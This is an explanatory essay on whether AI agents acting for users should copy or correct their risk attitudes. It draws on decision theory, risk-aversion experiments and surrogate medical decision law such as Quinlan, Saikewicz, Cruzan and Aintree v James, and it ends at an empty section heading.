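# Should AI acting for people copy their risk attitudes or correct them?

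## What it means to take a risk for someone else

Anyone who makes an uncertain choice for another person must decide how much risk to take. Relatives do this when they consent to surgery for an unconscious patient, and financial advisers do it when they invest a client's savings. They can follow the person's own attitude to risk or one they judge better for that person. Doctors, judges and philosophers have argued for decades over versions of this choice, mostly about patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face it too, because their systems have begun to spend and invest other people's money.

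In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma (2022) describes a person with a life-threatening condition who must choose between two treatments. Neither affects quality of life, and the person values every remaining year equally. Treatment 1 is certain to shorten the person's life by 2 years. Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all.

Suppose the person has 20 years left. Treatment 1 leaves them 18 years. Treatment 2 leaves them 20 years with probability 0.9 and 2 years with probability 0.1, which averages 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 2 = 18.2 years. By that measure, Treatment 2 is better by about ten weeks.

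A careful person may still take Treatment 1. Of the people who choose Treatment 2, nine in ten live for 20 years and one in ten lives for 2, so nobody lives the average of 18.2 years. The patient also chooses only once, so bad luck has no chance to even out. Someone can do the sum correctly and still decide that an average gain of ten weeks does not justify a one-in-ten chance of losing nearly everything. Thoma finds both choices intuitively rational, and a growing number of decision theorists agree that more than one attitude to risk can be rational. If they are right, a doctor or relative who knows the odds and what the patient values still does not know which treatment to pick.

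### Who acts for whom

The *principal* is the person for whom someone or something else acts. The principal is the patient in medical cases and the user when an AI system acts. A *surrogate* is a person who decides for someone who cannot decide for themselves, such as a wife who makes decisions for her husband while he is in a coma.

Whether a patient needs a surrogate depends on their *decision-making capacity*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, nearly all theorists accept that this requires being able to express a choice, understand the facts, appreciate that those facts apply to one's own life, and reason about them. Clinicians are supposed to assess capacity decision by decision, because the same patient may be able to consent to a vaccination but not to decide about a dangerous operation. A doctor who wrongly finds capacity leaves a vulnerable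 person unprotected, while wrongly denying it takes away a patient's power to run their own life.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions for a user with little supervision. Some already handle money. In November 2026, OpenAI launched a wallet that lets its agents buy things for certain American subscribers, though the user must authorize each purchase, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Two months earlier, the brokerage Robinhood began offering trading agents to millions of customers, Roberts reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026). Unlike the husband in a coma, these users can normally decide for themselves, and an agent that is unsure what they want can ask them.

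### Risk attitudes, values and beliefs

*Expected utility* is the average value of an option's possible results, each weighted by its probability. For an option *a* with possible outcomes o₁ to oₙ:

EU(a) = p(o₁) × u(o₁) + p(o₂) × u(o₂) + … + p(oₙ) × u(oₙ)

Here p(o) is the probability of outcome o, and u(o) is its utility, a number that measures how much the chooser values it. Treatment 2 has an expected utility of 18.2 when each year of life counts as one unit.

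A *risk attitude* is how much weight a person gives to the better and worse possible results of a gamble, beyond their probabilities and values. Risk-neutral people go by expected utility alone. Risk-averse people give up some expected utility for a safer option, and risk-seeking people give some up for a chance at the best result. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two coin-toss bets. In one, heads wins 10 units of utility and tails loses 1. In the other, heads wins 1,000,010 and tails loses 1,000,001. Both average 4.5, so a risk-neutral person is indifferent between them, though hardly anyone else would be.

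Some theorists hold that risk neutrality is the only rational attitude. One of their arguments starts from axioms that they think any rational preferences must obey. Another is that maximizing expected utility tends to do better than other policies in the long run. The long-run argument looks weakest in cases like the choice between the two treatments, which the patient faces only once.

*Loss aversion* is a narrower notion that means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Unlike a risk attitude in the general sense, it depends on a starting point, usually whatever the person has now. A patient who expected 20 more years will see Treatment 1 as a loss of 2 years, while one who expected to die this month will see it as a gain of nearly 18.

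A patient may make a cautious choice because of what she values, even if she isn't risk-averse. For example, a mother of young children might value each of the next ten years twice as much as each later year. Treatment 1 gives her 18 years for certain, worth 10 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 28 units. Treatment 2 gives her a 90% chance of 20 years, worth 30 units, and a 10% chance of 2 years, worth 4 units, for an expected value of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 4 = 27.4. She would therefore choose Treatment 1 without being risk-averse.

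Beliefs about the odds can also lead a patient to choose Treatment 1. If all years are valued equally, the two treatments break even when the chance of the bad result is one in nine, or about 11%. A risk-neutral patient who suspects that the doctor's 10% is really 12% will therefore take Treatment 1. Better evidence for the 10% figure would change that patient's mind, but not the mind of a patient who accepted the figure from the start and disliked the gamble. A surrogate who remembers only that the patient "always played it safe" cannot tell which reason the patient had, and may choose wrongly once the odds or the stakes change.

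An AI agent that knows what a person values and the odds of getting it may still not know which risks that person would take. Clatterbuck and her co-authors imagine two people, Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner out. Both value a meal at Restaurant A, which takes no reservations, more than twice as much as a meal at Restaurant B, which does. Both think they have about a 50% chance of getting into A and are certain of a table at B. Nate tries A, and Kate books B. An agent that knew only these values and odds would have identical information about the two, so it would send them to the same place and be wrong about one of them. An agent that maximized expected utility would be wrong about Kate. It would send her to A because a 50% chance of a meal more than twice as good is worth more than a certain meal at B, provided that a wasted trip counts as zero and no worse.

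An obvious objection is that Kate does not really value the restaurants as Nate does, since she sets store by a sure table. On this view her caution belongs inside her utilities. Economists often model risk aversion in just this way, and the arithmetic works. If utility is the square root of the years left, for instance, Treatment 1 scores about 4.24 and Treatment 2 about 4.17, so the cautious choice becomes the one with the higher expected utility. (Another approach, the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility, gives the attitude a separate term of its own.)

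Combining taste and risk attitude in a single utility number hides why people choose as they do. Clatterbuck and colleagues add a third diner, Tate, who dislikes the food at A and does not mind risk. Tate and Kate both book B, and the same utilities could describe them both. But if A offered a guaranteed table, Kate would presumably accept and Tate would not. An agent has to predict choices like that one, so it helps to record risk attitude separately.

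### How common risk aversion is

All this would matter little in practice if nearly everyone were risk-neutral. In the best-known measurement, *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave students and some business-school faculty at three American universities ten choices between two lotteries. The safer lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was the same for both lotteries and rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person picks the safer lottery four times and then switches. Anyone who stays with it longer accepts lower average winnings for safety.

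Participants then made the same ten choices with every prize multiplied by 20. Some of these choices were hypothetical, and for others the experimenters paid out in cash.

| Stakes | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, paid in cash | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| 20 times higher, hypothetical | 56% | 29% | 15% |
| 20 times higher, paid in cash | 81% | 13% | 6% |

Most people were cautious even over a few dollars, and higher stakes made them more cautious when the money was real. Of the 18 people who played for 90 times the original prizes, 6 chose the safer lottery until the riskier one was certain to pay its top prize of $346.50.

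Critics pointed out that participants had always faced the low stakes first, which might have exaggerated the effect. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects*, Holt and Laury (2005) therefore gave other students only one set of stakes each. The average number of safe choices out of ten still rose from 5.7 to 6.7 at higher stakes when the prizes were cash, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 when they were hypothetical. People seem to underestimate how cautious they will be when the money is real, so an agent that learns a user's attitude from a questionnaire may underestimate the user's caution.

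Some of this caution may reflect values, since an extra dollar usually means less to someone who already has many. That explanation is hard to believe for prizes under $4, which are too small to noticeably change anyone's wealth. The pattern is also not limited to American campuses. Clatterbuck and her co-authors cite a 1980 experiment in which nearly all of a group of Indian farmers showed some risk aversion in lotteries whose prizes could exceed a month's income.

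The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Elminejad, Havranek and colleagues pooled published estimates of risk aversion and found that journals tend to print the larger ones. After they corrected for this, the average was still clearly positive, at about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance, on a scale where 0 is neutral. Wu, Vieider and colleagues (2025) gathered 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that people's measured willingness to take risks also varied systematically with how researchers asked about it. Much of the variation between studies remained unexplained.

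A person's score on a risk test depends partly on the test, as comparisons between men and women show. Several popular tests regularly show women to be more cautious than men. But *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes* (Filippin and Crosetto, 2015) found a gender difference in fewer than a tenth of 54 replications of the Holt and Laury test, which together had more than 7,000 participants.

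Even so, the proportions are uneven enough to matter for design. An agent built to maximize expected winnings would have matched the choices of only 13% of participants when the larger prizes were real. An agent built to be cautious for everybody would have suited more of them, but it would still have overridden the participants who were risk-neutral or risk-seeking.

### Copying, correcting and three views

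*Copying* means acting on the principal's risk attitude, as far as the agent or surrogate knows it. *Correcting* means replacing that attitude, wholly or in part, with one that someone judges better for the principal. A trading agent is copying if it keeps a customer's money in government bonds because the customer is nervous. It is correcting if it moves some of that money into shares because nervous savers tend to end up with too little to retire on.

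The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a similar pair of legal standards for surrogates. Under *substituted judgment*, the surrogate chooses what the patient would have chosen. Under the *best-interests standard*, the surrogate chooses what is best for the patient. Substituted judgment is close to copying, though it covers the patient's values as well as their risk attitude. The best-interests standard leaves more room for correcting, but it does not settle the case of the two treatments alone, because a cautious person and a risk-neutral person disagree about which treatment is best.

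Thoma isolates the question of risk by supposing that the surrogate knows the patient's risk attitude and shares the patient's view of the outcomes and the odds. She distinguishes three views about which risk attitude the surrogate should use. On the *deferential* view, the surrogate must use the patient's own attitude, so a patient who would have taken Treatment 1 gets Treatment 1. On the *required* view, everyone must use the same fixed attitude when choosing for others, whatever the patient or the surrogate is like. If that attitude is risk neutrality, the same patient gets Treatment 2, but if it is the most cautious reasonable attitude, the patient may well get Treatment 1. On the *permissive* view, the surrogate may use any reasonable attitude, including their own, and so does nothing wrong by choosing either treatment.

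Clatterbuck and colleagues apply the three views to AI. A deferential agent books Restaurant B for Kate. An agent required to be risk-neutral takes the risk of trying A for her, as it does for Nate. The permissive view changes most when applied to software instead of people. A human surrogate already has a risk attitude, but someone has to build or train one into an agent, so permission to use any reasonable attitude in practice lets the developer choose which one.

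Mixed positions are possible, such as copying within limits, and the right answer may vary with the role. Thoma suggests that the duty to defer may well be stronger where the choice would ordinarily have been the person's own. A patient's treatment and a customer's trades are choices of this kind, but a health ministry's decision about which drugs to fund was never any single patient's to make.

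## Deciding for patients who cannot decide: substituted judgment and best interests

A competent adult may refuse a treatment that would save her life, and a surgeon who operates on her anyway commits an assault. That rule gives little help when the patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia and someone else, a surrogate, has to choose for her. The courts and legislatures that set standards for that choice seldom discussed risk attitudes directly. But most serious treatment decisions involve uncertain outcomes, so any standard also affects whose attitude to risk the surrogate uses.

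### The usual order

American courts and medical ethicists generally tell surrogates to look first for the patient's recorded wishes, such as a signed advance directive. If the patient left none, or left instructions that don't fit the case, the surrogate turns to substituted judgment and asks what the patient would have chosen. If nobody can tell, the surrogate decides according to the patient's best interests.

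The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave the best-known defence of this order in *Deciding for Others* (1990). They appealed to self-determination, a person's interest in running their own life. A patient who signs a directive while competent has already used her right to decide, so the directive is more than evidence of her preferences. Substituted judgment preserves some of that right, because the surrogate infers what she would have chosen from what she said and did. A surrogate who has no such evidence can be guided only by the patient's well-being.

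An advance directive must be genuine, the patient must have had capacity when making it, and it must cover the decision at hand. Few patients leave one. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, concurring in the US Supreme Court case *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), cited a 1982 poll in which 36% of people had given instructions about their care in case they became too sick to decide, and 23% had written them down. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) say in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* that most people still don't write directives, and that existing ones often fail to address the patient's actual situation.

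Even a clear directive can leave the question of risk open. Suppose a patient has written that she wants no ventilator if she has no hope of recovery. If the doctors put her chance of recovery at 5%, her husband can't tell from the directive what to do.

A surrogate using substituted judgment can draw on the patient's remarks, earlier medical choices and religious commitments, and on the memories of people who knew her well. Judging best interests requires medical evidence about the likely benefits and burdens of each option. It also requires some view of what makes a life go well, and doctors have no special authority on that question.

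The law review note *Tipping the Scales* traces substituted judgment to the English Court of Chancery, which used it to make gifts from the estates of people who had lost their reason. In 1816 the court allowed payments to a man's relatives because he would probably have supported them himself. American judges did not apply the idea to medicine until the twentieth century.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) separates two parts of the standard. The first is the factual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if they had the capacity to decide. The second is the moral claim that this decision is the right one to follow. A daughter may know what her reckless father would have chosen and still doubt that she should choose it for him, or she may be determined to do as he would have wished but not know what that is. Relatives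 often get the factual question wrong, which weakens the standard in practice even for people who accept the moral claim.

Taken literally, the question of what the patient would have chosen depends on their risk attitude as well as their goals. In Thoma's example, one treatment means a certain loss of two years and the other a small chance of losing far more. A wife who knew only how her husband valued his remaining years could not say which treatment he would have picked. A surrogate who fills that gap with her own risk attitude, or with risk neutrality, is no longer judging what the patient would have chosen.

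### Karen Quinlan

Modern American law on the subject starts with the New Jersey Supreme Court's 1976 decision *In Re Quinlan*. Karen Quinlan, aged 22, had suffered severe brain damage and was in a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient has reflexes but shows no sign of awareness. Her father asked for authority to disconnect her respirator, against her doctors' advice. Friends had testified that she had talked about life support in earlier conversations, but the judges found this testimony too weak to establish what she would have wanted.

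They nevertheless let her family and guardian use their best judgment about whether she would refuse the respirator. Otherwise, the court reasoned, she would lose her right to refuse just because she could not exercise it. It added that if the family concluded she would refuse, society should accept the decision, because the overwhelming majority of people would choose the same for themselves.

That last step replaces what Quinlan would have chosen with what most people would choose. Most people's choices are some evidence of hers, but weak evidence when people differ. This hardly mattered in her case, because the court thought that nearly everyone would refuse to go on living without any prospect of awareness. It would matter a great deal in the choice between the two treatments, where reasonable patients disagree. The outcome was also less certain than the judges supposed. They expected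 her to die sooner without the machine, but she breathed on her own after its removal and lived until 1985.

### Joseph Saikewicz

A patient may have had wishes about treatment that nobody recorded, but Joseph Saikewicz probably never had any. He was 67, had a severe intellectual disability and a mental age of about three, and had lived in state institutions in Massachusetts. In April 1976, doctors found that he had an acute form of leukemia. Chemotherapy offered a 30% to 50% chance of a remission lasting between 2 and 13 months, or somewhat longer, but it would also cause unpleasant side effects that he could not understand. *Is 'substituted judgment' a valid legal concept?* reports that the two doctors attending him advised against it.

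A probate judge agreed that Saikewicz was better off without the treatment, and the state's highest court affirmed the decision that July. He died of pneumonia in September, apparently without pain. The court explained its reasons in 1977, relying on substituted judgment. It argued that people who lack capacity have the same rights as everyone else because they have the same human dignity, so Saikewicz had a right to refuse treatment. It concluded that a court should work out what he would have decided if he were competent, while taking into account that he was not and never would be.

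Most competent patients with Saikewicz's disease accepted chemotherapy. The Massachusetts court thought this had little bearing on what he would choose, since other patients know why they are suffering and he would only have felt strangers hurting him. The court was more faithful to substituted judgment than the New Jersey court had been, because it considered how the treatment would feel to this patient rather than relying on what most patients chose.

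They had evidence about his likely experience but none about how he would have weighed an uncertain benefit against certain discomfort. The gap can decide the case. Take the middle of each range, a 40% chance of 7.5 extra months, and measure the suffering that treatment would cause by the number of comfortable months it would cancel out. A risk-neutral person accepts the treatment if the suffering cancels less than 0.4 × 7.5 = 3 months. Now suppose a more cautious person has exactly the same values but gives a 40% chance of the better result only the weight that a risk-neutral person would give a 16% chance. That person accepts only if the suffering cancels less than 0.16 × 7.5 = 1.2 months. If the true figure is 2 months, one accepts and the other refuses. (The 16% is 0.4 squared, a common way to model caution in theories that treat risk attitude separately from value.)

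Saikewicz had likes, dislikes and fears, but no settled attitude to gambles over months of life. If he had been competent, he would have had a different upbringing, different relationships and a different mind, so nothing in his actual life could show whether he would have been bold or timid about such gambles.

In 1981, New York's highest court declined to use substituted judgment for John Storar, a 52-year-old man with bladder cancer who had lacked capacity throughout his adult life. According to the US Supreme Court's later summary of the case, the New York judges called it unrealistic to ask what he would want if he were competent. They required blood transfusions to continue because these did not cause him excessive pain and he would have deteriorated without them. Buchanan and Brock likewise reserved substituted judgment for people who once had capacity and used best interests for those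 who never did.

Defenders of the Massachusetts approach worry that this leaves disabled people with fewer options than others, because only someone who was once competent could refuse treatment. But a surrogate can also refuse treatment on best-interests grounds when it would do more harm than good. A best-interests test could plausibly have produced both results, since chemotherapy offered Saikewicz a modest chance of benefit with a heavy burden, while transfusions kept Storar alive with a lighter one. The Massachusetts judges rejected the best-interests standard in one passage but used the phrase "best interests" in another. A best-interests test still requires a risk attitude, but it makes clear that the attitude comes from the people deciding.

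### Nancy Cruzan and the burden of proof

In 1985 the New Jersey court tried to spell out how much evidence a surrogate needs to refuse treatment. The case, *In re Conroy*, concerned an 84-year-old nursing-home resident with a feeding tube. If there was clear evidence that the patient would have refused treatment, a surrogate could refuse it for her. If there was some trustworthy evidence, but it was less clear, the surrogate could stop treatment only if the pain of continued life markedly outweighed its satisfactions. If there was no trustworthy evidence, the surrogate could stop treatment only if it was causing so much suffering that continuing it would be inhumane. In every other case, the court preferred to err on the side of preserving life.

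Missouri was stricter. Nancy Cruzan lost control of her car in January 1983 and went without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes. This left her in a persistent vegetative state, and experts thought she might live another thirty years. Her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her through a tube. About a year before the accident, she had told a housemate that she would not want to go on living if she were sick or injured unless she could live "at least halfway normally". A trial court considered this enough, but Missouri's supreme court disagreed because it required either a formal living will or clear and convincing evidence of her wishes.

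In 1990 the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Constitution allowed Missouri to demand such evidence and to refuse to rely on the substituted judgment of her parents. The justices accepted that they were loving parents, but close relatives may find it painful to watch a patient continue in a condition they regard as hopeless, and their view may differ from the patient's.

The majority justified the high standard of proof by comparing the two possible mistakes. Keeping a patient alive against her wishes leaves room for correction, for example if new evidence of her wishes turns up or medicine advances, whereas withdrawing treatment by mistake is irreversible. A state may therefore put more of the risk of error on those who want to stop treatment.

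The argument has a simple mathematical form, though the justices did not put it this way. Let *p* be the probability that the patient would have refused treatment. Let *K* be the harm of keeping alive someone who would have refused, and *W* the harm of withdrawing treatment from someone who would have wanted it. Stopping has the lower expected harm when (1 − p) × W is less than p × K, which is the same as:

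p > W / (W + K)

If wrongly stopping treatment and wrongly continuing it are equally bad, a surrogate should stop once the patient would probably refuse it. If wrongly stopping is three times as bad, she should stop only once the probability of refusal passes 75%.

Justice William Brennan argued in his dissent that both mistakes are irrevocable, because a patient kept alive against her wishes cannot get those years back or change her family's last memories of her. Some people dread that outcome more than a premature death and would set *K* above *W*. Missouri's rule applied the state's own weights to them unless they had left strong evidence of their wishes. This was a form of correcting through a rule of evidence, even though the official aim was still to follow the patient's choice.

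The ruling allowed states to set a high standard but did not require them to. According to EBSCO's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health*, Missouri's courts later accepted new evidence about Cruzan's wishes and granted her family's request. She died in December 1990.

### Best interests in England

English law has no separate step for substituted judgment. According to the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), doctors may not give a treatment if the patient has refused it in a valid advance decision, or if an attorney chosen by the patient or a deputy appointed by a court has the power to refuse it and does so. In all other cases, the question is whether the treatment is in the patient's best interests. Attorneys and deputies must also act in the patient's best interests.

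Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, does not define best interests. It lists steps for the decision-maker to take. They must consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, involve them as far as possible, and consult carers and others with an interest in their welfare. If the decision concerns life-sustaining treatment, a wish to bring about the person's death must not be the motive. Subsection 6 also requires them to consider, as far as they reasonably can:

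- the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything they wrote while they had capacity;
- the beliefs and values that would probably influence their decision if they had capacity;
- any other factors that they would probably consider.

A surrogate using substituted judgment would collect much the same information as one applying the best-interests test, but the two tests officially differ. The government's explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* describe best interests as an objective test, not a judgment of what the person would have wanted. They also state that no factor on the Act's list has priority over another.

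The Supreme Court gave the patient's own point of view more weight in the case of David James. James, a musician in his late sixties, went into hospital in May 2012 and needed a ventilator after an infection and organ failure. He later had a stroke and a cardiac arrest, but he still recognized his wife and son and seemed to enjoy their visits. His doctors wanted permission to withhold three treatments if he got worse: cardiopulmonary resuscitation, kidney filtration and strong drugs for low blood pressure. His family disagreed because he had been determined to beat cancer, and they believed he would feel the same way now.

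The trial judge refused the hospital's request for a declaration, but the Court of Appeal reversed him. One of the appeal judges, Lady Justice Arden, reasoned that where James's wishes were in doubt, the court should assume he would act as a reasonable person would. Lady Hale, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, rejected this reasoning. She wrote that the purpose of the test is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view", and she endorsed the Law Commission's advice that best interests should contain "a strong element of 'substituted judgment'". But the patient's wishes need not prevail, and they may have changed under the strain of illness.

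Lady Hale's disagreement with Arden matters for risk. Arden's "reasonable patient" has a single attitude to risk, which judges supply and then apply to everyone whose own wishes are unclear. This resembles the required view from the philosophical debate. Lady Hale's test allows for a patient who would accept worse odds than most people.

James may have been such a patient. The lawyers on both sides agreed that he would probably want treatment "up to the point where it became hopeless". This could describe his risk attitude, since he would take small chances that others would decline. It could also reflect his goals, since he loved his family so much that even a small chance of more time with them was worth the pain. Either way, the statement could guide decisions as his odds changed. When the trial judge heard the case in early December, two of the treatments had already worked for him. By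 the time of the appeal on 21 December, his condition had collapsed, and resuscitation would probably have failed or left him with more brain damage. James died on 31 December 2012. The Supreme Court later decided that the trial judge had applied the right test, but that the Court of Appeal had still reached the right result because the facts had changed.

The Act does not mention attitudes to risk. The subsection on beliefs and values probably covers them, because they influence decisions. The subsection on factors the person would consider fits less well, because people who choose cautiously or boldly don't usually consider their own attitude to risk as a factor. So a conscientious surrogate would take the patient's attitude into account but would not have to follow it. In a 2016 case about Paul Briggs, a police officer with severe brain damage, a judge of the Court of Protection went further.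 He held that when a court can establish with enough certainty what the patient would have decided about life-sustaining treatment, that decision should generally prevail.

The overlap runs in both directions. A model statute published by American law commissioners in 1993 and adopted by several states requires surrogates to follow the patient's known wishes and otherwise to decide by the patient's best interest. In judging that interest, they must consider the patient's personal values. Refolo and colleagues give a reason to expect this overlap, namely that many people regard getting what one prefers as strong evidence of well-being, or even as part of it. The two standards conflict mainly when a patient's known preference looks bad for the patient, which can happen when the patient has a strong taste for risk or a strong fear of it.

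### The United Nations challenge

Disability-rights lawyers have attacked the best-interests standard more fundamentally, using the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The United Nations adopted this treaty in 2006, and Britain ratified it in 2009. Article 12 recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. It requires states to help them exercise that capacity, with safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences".

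In 2014 the committee of experts that monitors the treaty published its interpretation of the article. It called on states to abolish systems in which someone else decides for a disabled person based on an objective view of their interests. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee wanted decisions to rest on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". It also insisted that any protection respect a person's right to take risks and make mistakes.

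The committee's standard starts from the actual person, including whatever they can express now through words, gestures or behaviour, rather than from the imaginary competent patient used in substituted judgment. It gives no weight to a finding that the person lacks capacity. On risk, it leans clearly towards copying the person's attitude. A woman who has always accepted danger for the sake of independence should not lose that option because she has had a stroke.

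Critics point out that the treaty requires measures affecting legal capacity to be proportionate, last as short a time as possible and undergo regular review. Those conditions make most sense if the drafters expected people to keep making some decisions for others. When they ratified the treaty, Canada and Australia stated that they understood it to permit such decisions, and the committee's interpretation, though influential, does not bind states. Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that following the committee could leave people without treatment during severe mental illness, when their refusals may endanger them and do not reflect what they want at other times.

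The psychiatrist George Szmukler has tried to defend the phrase by distinguishing its two terms. He takes a person's *will* to be their deep and lasting commitments and their *preferences* to be what they want at the moment. The two usually agree, but when they conflict, he argues that others should follow the will. His proposal makes the standard easier to apply, but it again requires someone to judge which of a person's attitudes are lasting, a kind of judgment the committee had hoped to eliminate.

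Saikewicz is a harder case for the committee. An interpreter could tell from his behaviour that he hated pain and disliked strangers handling him, and that evidence deserved weight. But no one could tell from his gestures whether he would accept a month of discomfort for a 40% chance of remission. On that question, the "best interpretation" is either a guess or an unstated judgment about what is good for him.

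Some governments have moved partway toward the UN committee's position. Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act, which took effect in 2023, drops the phrase "best interests" and requires those who assist a person to give effect to the person's past and present will and preferences as far as practicable. They must still act for the person's benefit. In 2017 the Law Commission recommended that decision-makers in England and Wales give particular weight to a person's wishes and feelings, but Parliament left this out of the amending Act it passed in 2019. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 was still in force in June 2026, though some further amendments had yet to take effect. A decision-maker in England may therefore decide against a patient's known wishes, which the UN committee would not accept.

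### A gambler

Ray, an imaginary retired bus driver, has bet £50 on horses every Saturday for forty years, usually at long odds. A stroke leaves him unable to manage money or consent to treatment. His daughter holds a power of attorney and has to make both kinds of decision for him.

The factual part of substituted judgment seems easy for the bets, because Ray would have kept placing them. What his daughter ought to do depends on why he would have. If he loves the races and can still watch them, £50 a week buys him an enjoyable afternoon. The explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* include lifestyle choices among the things to consider, so she could reasonably keep up the habit under either standard if he can afford it. She would then be serving a goal of his, and his attitude to risk would hardly matter.

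Suppose instead that Ray no longer notices the races. The bets now offer only a chance of money, and he would lose on average because bookmakers set odds in their own favour. Only a liking for long shots or a mistake about the odds could make such bets attractive. Under a literal reading of substituted judgment, his daughter would continue the bets, but under best interests she would almost certainly have to stop. Ray was free to bet unwisely while he had capacity, but his daughter has to show that what she does is good for him.

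Then the doctors offer Ray the choice between a certain loss of two years and a 10% chance of losing eighteen. His gambling is weak evidence that he would take the risk, because he bet £50 a week, not most of his remaining life, and Holt and Laury found that people become more cautious as real stakes rise. His daughter could learn more from a record of checkups he attended or operations he declined than from his betting slips. If that record shows that he took chances with his health too, substituted judgment supports the riskier treatment. Best interests also permits it, because neither treatment is clearly better and his own attitude can reasonably break the tie.

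### A patient whose values changed

Ines, also imaginary, was an accountant who insured everything she owned and told her children to put her in the safest nursing home they could find. She now has moderate dementia and lives in a nursing home. She loves to walk alone in a garden with uneven steps, where a fall could break her hip. When staff keep her inside, she stands at the door and cries.

Substituted judgment gives two answers here, because the earlier Ines would have locked the door, while a competent person with the tastes Ines has now might well leave it open. Philosophers have debated this problem mainly over life-sustaining treatment. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He argued that if she had earlier signed an instruction refusing treatment, doctors should honour it, because her considered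 convictions about what made her life good still counted. Rebecca Dresser replied that carers should look after the person in front of them, who may no longer understand or care about those convictions.

Dworkin's argument supports following the earlier Ines's caution only if caution was one of her convictions. It may have been, since some people are proud of their prudence and would hate to become reckless. But she may have been cautious only to protect other things, such as her health and her freedom to go where she liked. Locking her in would then follow her old attitude to risk but undermine the goals it once served. Her children have to find out whether she valued caution for its own sake or only for what it protected.

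Dresser's argument favours the open door. But some forms of dementia make people impulsive, and a patient who steps into traffic may have failed to see the danger rather than acquired a new attitude to risk. A wish that remains steady for months and brings obvious pleasure is better evidence of what matters to her now.

English law requires Ines's carers to weigh her past and present wishes together without ranking them. In a 2007 case about a woman with schizophrenia, Mr Justice Munby warned against trying to remove every risk from a vulnerable person's life, and asked what good it does to make someone safer if it only makes them miserable. Under that approach, the staff would probably let Ines into the garden, perhaps with a handrail and someone nearby. This would serve both her present pleasure and her older wish not to get hurt, without adopting either her earlier extreme caution or her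 present indifference to the steps.

### A child

Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah, a 12-year-old whose leukemia treatment had damaged her heart. Doctors recommended a heart transplant and thought she would probably die within months without one. The operation also carried risks, and Hannah wanted to go home with palliative care instead. Her case is based on that of Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a transplant in 2008. Jones later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she was glad she had.

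A baby in the same position would have no past wishes or risk attitude, so surrogates could not use substituted judgment. They use best interests instead, and the risk attitude comes from the adults. Parents usually have some latitude, but they may not make choices that they can expect to cause serious harm. This resembles the permissive view with limits, because parents may choose a riskier or a safer operation, and courts step in only when a choice falls outside the reasonable range.

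Hannah is different because she has views, and they deserve more weight as her understanding grows. Some older children can decide alone. In Massachusetts, according to the Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Medical Treatment Decisions for Children in DCF Custody*, a minor capable of informed consent may agree to treatment without her parents' knowledge if keeping it from them serves her best interests. But courts have sometimes overruled young people who had capacity when they refused treatment that would probably have saved their lives. The stakes in such cases are extreme, a refusal may be irreversible, and weighing a dangerous operation against near-certain death requires a grasp of risk that many adults lack.

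As an adult, Jones came to welcome the operation. Wilkinson and colleagues consider whether AI might one day predict such later opinions. They conclude that a prediction could inform a judgment of a child's best interests but could not be the basis for substituted judgment the way it can for adults. Substituted judgment respects choices that a person was once able to make, and a young child has not yet made any.

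The treatment may also shape the patient's later opinion of it. A girl who survives a risky operation may grow up thinking such risks are worth taking, while one whose parents chose the cautious course may come to share their caution. The parents could then correctly predict their child's approval whichever course they chose, so the prediction would give them no reason to prefer one.

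## Acting for people who can still decide: lawyers, attorneys and advisers

Ray's daughter has to guess what he would want because he can no longer tell her. The main objection to using medical surrogates as the model for AI agents is that most users can still say what they want. On this view, a better model is the people whom capable adults hire or appoint to act for them, such as lawyers and financial advisers.

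The objection counts most heavily against correcting. Under section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, everyone must assume that a person has the capacity to decide until someone establishes otherwise. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help have failed, and an unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity. The duty to act in a person's best interests applies only to people who lack capacity. A son therefore can't treat his mother's wish to take a bad gamble as proof that she lacks capacity, and then stop her for her own good. A sudden, uncharacteristic bet may be a reason to check whether she understands the odds, but if she does, she is free to make it.

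But her freedom to take the gamble does not oblige anyone to help her. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that a financial adviser cannot stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help him do it. An agent who disagrees with a principal might argue, decline to act, or override the decision, and the law treats these responses very differently.

### A settlement offer

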